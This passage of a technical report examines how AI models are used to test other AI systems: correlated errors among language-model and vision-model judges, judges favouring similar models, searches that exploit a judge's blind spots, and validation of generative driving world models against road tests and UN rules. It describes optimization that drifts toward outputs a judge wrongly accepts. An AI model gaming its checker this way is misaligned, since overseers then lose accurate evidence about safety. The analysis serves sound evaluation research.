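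This can happen with judges too, even if their training had nothing in common. Suppose that 90 per cent of bad images are easy, and each of two judges accepts 5 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent are hard, and each judge accepts 55 per cent of those. Each judge then accepts 10 per cent of bad images overall. If their mistakes were unrelated across all bad images, both judges would accept the same image 1 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated only within each group, the figure is 3.25 per cent, because both judges make more mistakes on the hard images.

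Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem, and they point out that several versions may still be more reliable than one, though by less than the theory predicted. Testing can't measure the size of this gain in very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

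### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Language models often share errors on text questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked a wrong answer at random. For another 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

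After allowing for other factors such as accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about 2 points in the first set and 7 in the second, so choosing a judge from another company removes little of the overlap. More accurate models also had more similar errors, whoever made them.

Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error when they had all given the right answer. This could explain part of the link between shared errors and accuracy.

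*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement between language models and corrects it for their accuracy, using a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they give to each one. Expected agreement is that chance for two independent models with the same accuracies. The researchers divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Agreement beyond chance was higher among the more accurate models.

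Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 per cent against 41. The jury in the weather study showed no sign of favouring models from its members' own companies, but judges can also favour similar models from other companies.

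Neither study gives a value of r for two VLMs that judge images. Both used text questions and models that are no longer current, and the 60 per cent figure covers only cases in which both models were wrong. But given these results, a tester who assumes that r is zero needs evidence.

### When a search fools the judge

A judge that does well on a random sample of images can still do badly in a search, because the search looks for images that the tested model gets wrong and the judge accepts. Genuine failures meet both conditions, but so do mislabelled images that the judge has missed.

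Suppose that one in 10,000 of the variants that a search tries is a genuine failure and one in 1,000 has a wrong label. If the judge accepts every genuine failure and 10 per cent of the mislabelled images, it accepts both kinds equally often, so half of the failures that the search reports are mislabelled images. Requiring a second, equally accurate judge to agree would reduce that share to 35 per cent if the correlation between the two judges' mistakes (r) is 0.5, or to 9 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated.

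These figures assume that the search tries variants at random. A search that uses the judge's score to choose its next variants will move towards images that the judge overrates. Even a carefully measured false acceptance rate for the judge won't apply to images selected this way.

Robotics has a similar problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that write, test and revise robot programs, often with a learned judge deciding whether the robot succeeded. On one benchmark, the best of 13 VLM-based detectors of failed tasks had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Li and colleagues call for checks that are "reliable enough to trust under search".

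One precaution is to apply a second judge only to the finished images, so that the search can't adapt to its scores. But if r is high, the second judge will make mistakes on many of the images that the first one misjudged.

### Can a tester break the circle?

Shared errors are a much bigger problem when a test finds no failures than when a person has confirmed a failure. One image in ImageNet-D shows a bench in a swimming pool, and CLIP labels it "swimming trunks". If a person looks at the picture and sees a bench, CLIP is wrong, whatever else Stable Diffusion has failed to learn. However, this check can't rule out that an artefact in the image caused the mistake, and it doesn't show that the model is safe under conditions where no failures turned up.

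Using models with different training data should lower r, and so should using checks that involve no learning. A simulator's record of where the road is, or an inpainting mask, isn't affected by gaps in web photographs. But such checks cover only what someone thought to specify, and a mask that keeps the road in place doesn't test whether the fog around it looks right. Differences in training data can also be smaller than they seem. ImageNet-D's generator and the CLIP models it tested had different developers and training collections, but the generator's training data had been filtered with CLIP. Even completely separate data wouldn't remove the correlation that arises because some images are hard for every model.

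Real data can expose errors that the generator, the tested model and the judge share, because real conditions, such as a wheelchair user in fog, occur whether or not a generator can draw them. A developer can list the conditions in which a detector has failed on real roads and check how many of them the generated tests would have found. This check can reveal conditions that the generator can't draw, or whose real photographs the judge rejects. The correlations in the previous section can't reveal these gaps, because they compare models only on conditions that somebody has both generated and photographed.

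The same comparison gives a rough estimate of how many failure conditions remain undiscovered. Suppose generated tests find 40 conditions in which a detector fails, road data reveal 30, and 20 are on both lists. The generated tests found two thirds of the conditions on the road list. If the two methods are independent, the generated tests should also have found about two thirds of all such conditions, which puts the total at about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten would remain undiscovered. But conditions that are rare on the road are usually rare in training photographs too, so both methods will tend to miss the same ones, and the number undiscovered is probably higher than ten.

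## When can a generated driving world count as safety evidence?

In the driving tests described earlier, generative models repainted the scenery while a conventional simulator kept track of the road, the car and everything around it. A world model takes over much of the simulator's job too. It is a learned model that predicts what a driving system will observe after each of its actions, so a tester can use it to generate a whole drive. A typical test runs in a loop:

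1. The tester starts from a recorded scene.
2. The driving system receives the camera images and plans a path for the next few seconds.
3. An ordinary vehicle model calculates how far the car moves and turns along the first part of that path.
4. The world model generates the next camera images from the earlier ones and this movement.
5. The driving system plans again from the generated images.

This is a closed-loop test, because the system's actions change what it sees next. It can reveal errors that build up over time. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a planner further to improve its score on individual plans, which rose from 0.784 to 0.809. But its success rate when driving in a generated world fell from 84.4 to 78.1 per cent. One cause was that each plan began about 0.7 m/s faster than the car was going. This hardly affected the score of a single plan,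 but the car followed only the start of each plan before the planner made a new one, so the extra speed accumulated.

### Two systems from 2026

The ZYT AI Team's *ZYT-World* (2026) generates seven camera views at 4 frames per second on two graphics cards. Its inputs include the car's movement and boxes that mark other road users and traffic lights, so a tester can repeat the same approach to a junction but have the light turn red.

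To reach that speed, the team trained a version that needs one denoising step instead of 40. Three standard measures of visual quality worsened by at most 11 per cent. The team also ran an object detector on generated videos and on the matching real ones. The agreement between the two sets of detections, measured by F1 score, fell from 0.712 to 0.581, or 18 per cent. This drop is more worrying than the loss of visual quality, because a driving system has to find the objects around it. All these measurements compare videos without running a driving system, and the team calls them "not a substitute for policy-level closed-loop evaluation".

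*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (Xiaomi Auto World Model Team, 2026) compares closed-loop tests of six versions of the team's driving model in the generated world with tests in real vehicles. The team reports that the versions ranked in the same order for two kinds of error, hazardous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84.

The paper doesn't explain why the correlations are negative. They would make sense if higher simulation scores meant better driving and the road tests counted errors. If both counted errors, the versions that did worst in simulation would tend to do best on the road. The correlations are also imprecise because they come from only six versions. By Fisher's method, the plausible ranges are −0.24 to −0.99 for lane changes and −0.09 to −0.98 for braking. They should be wider still because all six are versions of one model.

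### Who tests the simulator?

Engineers normally trust the simulator and doubt the driving system, because they can check the simulator's tyre model against real tyres and its camera model against a real camera, then report the remaining error. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that a generative world model does not warrant this trust. It is itself an unvalidated learned model, so it needs testing as much as the driving system does.

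A world model is harder to validate than a conventional simulator because it has few parts that engineers can check separately, so a good result in one situation is weaker evidence about the next. Its gap from reality has been called immeasurable because nobody has a recording of a future that didn't happen, but that goes a little too far. Conventional simulators also predict futures that nobody recorded, and a developer can repeat a manoeuvre with a real car on a test track.

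Some parts of a generated driving world may still be conventional simulation. In the simulator Xiaomi uses for training, formulas calculate the car's position from its planned path, so generated snow won't make the car skid unless those formulas account for its effect on grip.

The training data cause a further problem. A world model learns

p(o′ | o, a)

where o is what the cameras show now, a is the car's action and o′ is what they show next. The examples come mostly from logs of human driving. If drivers in situation o choose action a with probability π(a | o), then n recordings of that situation contain about n · π(a | o) examples of the action. Suppose the logs contain 100,000 scenes in which a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead, and one driver in 50,000 accelerates. The world model then has two examples from which to learn what happens next.

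Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. A faulty driving system may accelerate in exactly this kind of scene, so the prediction is least reliable in the cases that matter most for safety testing.

More logs may not solve this, because drivers choose their actions in response to what they see. Perhaps the two drivers accelerated because the pedestrian was already stepping back. The world model could then learn that pedestrians get out of the way when the car accelerates, and generate a harmless outcome for a dangerous mistake.

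The *ZYT-World* data show how few examples of rare conditions a driving dataset can contain. Even after the team kept more of the rare conditions and fewer of the common ones, rain, fog and snow together made up only 6.3 per cent of the data, speeds above 86 km/h made up less than 1 per cent, and pedestrians were still rare. The team also removed about 2 per cent of the clips because dirt on the lens or heavy rain or snow had badly degraded them, although a car on the road has to cope with such images.

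Xiaomi's team added collisions and aggressive manoeuvres from conventional simulators, including CARLA runs in which they deliberately disturbed the car's driving. They also used a video generator to create dangerous scenes from 10,000 driving clips, and people reviewed the results. This fills some gaps, but the world model may also learn the mistakes of the simulators and the video generator.

### Five levels of evidence

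Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a world model must pass in sequence. They adapted the levels from the methods engineers use to approve conventional simulators.

| Level | What the developer has to show | What a test result then supports |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video is coherent and looks real | Nothing about the driving system |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions produce correspondingly different videos | Only that the world responds to the driving system |
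| L2: envelope-declared | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the program refuses anything outside them | A valid result within those limits |
| L3: failure-attributable | The developer can tell whether the world model or the driving system caused a failure at or beyond the limits | An explanation of such failures, though results outside the limits still don't count |
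| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the limits, results agree with real outcomes | Safety evidence |

A test in which a car approaches a pedestrian illustrates the levels. At L0, the pedestrian looks real. At L1, the pedestrian gets closer more slowly if the car brakes. At L2, the distance to the pedestrian shrinks as it would in reality, and the program won't generate a night scene if it was trained only on daytime video. At L3, if the pedestrian splits in two and the car hits one half, a developer can trace the failure to the world model. At L4, driving systems that stop for generated pedestrians also stop for real ones.

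L2 is hard to reach because a world model's limits depend on its training data and nobody specifies them in advance. Oefinger and colleagues suggest conformal prediction as one way to detect unfamiliar inputs. The developer computes an unfamiliarity score for n familiar examples that weren't used in training, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th score. With α = 0.05, the program wrongly rejects at most 5 per cent of new familiar inputs on average, but it isn't guaranteed to catch any given share of unfamiliar ones.

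Xiaomi's comparison with road tests is the kind of evidence L4 requires, but it wouldn't count under this scheme yet because the paper doesn't state the limits L2 requires. A developer who considers agreement with real cars more important than any of the lower levels would still need those limits to know which new scenes the agreement covers. The scheme is still a proposal, and Oefinger and colleagues haven't established that its five levels are sufficient or in the right order.

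### Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two open driving world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, with 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. A separate network estimated the car's path from each generated video, and they compared this path with the commanded one.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
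| Fréchet distance from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Fréchet distance, version more sensitive to motion | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Manoeuvre matched the command | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Ended within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest tested time with an average distance of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video looked better, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. A developer who chose by visual quality would have picked the worse test environment. Zeng and Dong (2026) likewise warn in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that better visual fidelity doesn't necessarily lead to safer closed-loop driving.

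Both models beat the 12.5 per cent expected by chance, which is enough for L1. But Epona carried out the wrong manoeuvre in 46 per cent of clips, and both models were poor at starting and stopping. In a pedestrian test, a driving system could brake correctly while the generated video showed the car driving on.

The times in the last row are also less reassuring than they seem, because the 1.8-metre threshold applies to the average error along the path. Oefinger and colleagues chose it because it is half the width of a lane. If the error grows steadily from zero, the final error is twice the average, or about 3.4 metres for each model at its time limit. Some of that may be distance ahead or behind rather than to the side, but this also matters when a pedestrian is in front of the car. A car braking from 50 km/h at 7 m/s² needs about 2 seconds to stop, so Vista's 1.6 seconds would end before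 it stopped.

The results from two models show that visual quality and command-following can diverge, but not how often they do. The comparison was also slightly uneven because the researchers generated the Epona videos themselves but took the Vista videos from an earlier benchmark. Neither model has reached L2 because the researchers compared the videos only with the commands, not with measurements of real driving, and didn't test whether unfamiliar inputs could be refused.

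### Do real and generated frames lead to the same plans?

Zhu and colleagues ran their closed-loop tests in OmniDreams, a world model from NVIDIA. The tests covered 90 four-second events, all from one recorded drive through a city centre. They checked in two ways whether the generated world itself caused failures.

In the first check, the car followed the human driver's recorded path through the generated world and completed all 90 events. In the second, the planner received real frames and simulated versions of them. The endpoints of its four-second plans differed by a median of 0.15 metres between the two versions, and its decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0 per cent of frames.

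This is better evidence than a visual score because it measures the effect on a driving system. But a median doesn't show how large the worst differences were. The planner makes seven or eight plans per event, so if the 1 per cent of plans that disagreed were spread at random, about 7 per cent of events would contain at least one. They may instead be concentrated in a few difficult scenes.

Like the reconstruction controls described earlier, both checks test the generator close to the human driver's recorded drive, but the planner's own mistakes would take the car away from it. Both also detect only failures that the simulation causes, so a generated world that hid some of the planner's real failures could still pass both.

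The setup has only a front camera, and each run is kept short so that the images don't become distorted. Other road users repeat their recorded movements, so a pedestrian won't jump back and a driver behind won't brake. After further training, the planner succeeded in 95.2 per cent of events, but Zhu and colleagues measured this in the generated world, not on the road.

### What the rules require

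The global rules on automated driving mentioned earlier date from June 2026. They are UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. At a UN session reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence.

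Virtual tests can be part of the safety evidence if the tools are credible. The Star's *UN adopts new driverless rules* (2026) reports that assessors will check whether simulation models accurately reflect real conditions and reliably predict how the driving system behaves. A world model backed only by good visual scores wouldn't meet that requirement.

Older texts contain related requirements:

- UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, allows simulation if the manufacturer shows that its results correlate with physical tests.
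- The UN regulation on driver assistance has an annex on the credibility of virtual tools, as the contents list on EUR-Lex shows.
- ISO 21448, on hazards that arise without any part breaking down, treats conditions outside a system's stated limits as a source of risk, according to Oefinger and colleagues.
- ISO/PAS 8800 concerns the safety of AI built into road vehicles, whereas a world model used for testing stays outside the car.

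Oefinger and colleagues write that existing approval methods, including ISO 21448, were developed for conventional simulators and that nobody has adapted them to generative world models. They cite a 2024 IEEE white paper that mentions world models but sets no criteria for accepting their results.

Their paper doesn't discuss Regulation 185. Siddartha Khastgir, an expert on automated driving, describes the regulation as technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). So a generated world would presumably have to meet the same credibility requirement as any other virtual test. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the draft guidance mentions simulation credibility but not generative models.

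How closely a virtual test must match reality is also only partly settled. A UN workshop in May 2026 discussed wider use of virtual testing in vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, the participants still had to agree on points including uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a separate UN group on AI in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027.

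### A sample safety argument

Suppose a developer wants to include a generated world in a safety case. A small part of the argument might look like this:

- **Claim:** In daytime fog, at up to 50 km/h, the car stops for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead.
- **Evidence:** The car stopped in all of 1,000 generated runs, within the fog levels and speeds for which the developer has validated the world model. It also stopped in 50 matching runs with a dummy on a test track.
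- **Main doubt:** The generated world may hide failures that would happen on the road.

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in the generated world is below 0.3 per cent. To apply this to the road, let p be the real failure rate and d the share of real failures that would also appear in the generated world. Then p · d is below 0.003, so

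p < 0.003 / d

The real failure rate is below 0.33 per cent if d is 0.9, but could be as high as 3 per cent if d is 0.1. Even the lower figure allows one failure in 300 such encounters, far too many for public roads. More generated tests would reduce the 0.003 but wouldn't change d. The 50 track runs don't help measure d either, because the car never failed in them.

The developer could measure d by making the driving system worse on purpose, for example by delaying its braking. Suppose these weakened versions hit the dummy in 40 track runs, and 36 of those failures also occur when the developer repeats the runs in the generated world. The estimate of d is 0.9, with a plausible range of about 0.77 to 0.96. This estimate applies only to the kinds of fault the developer introduced. An unexpected fault could lead to actions that are much rarer in the training data, and the generated world might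 reproduce far fewer of the resulting failures.
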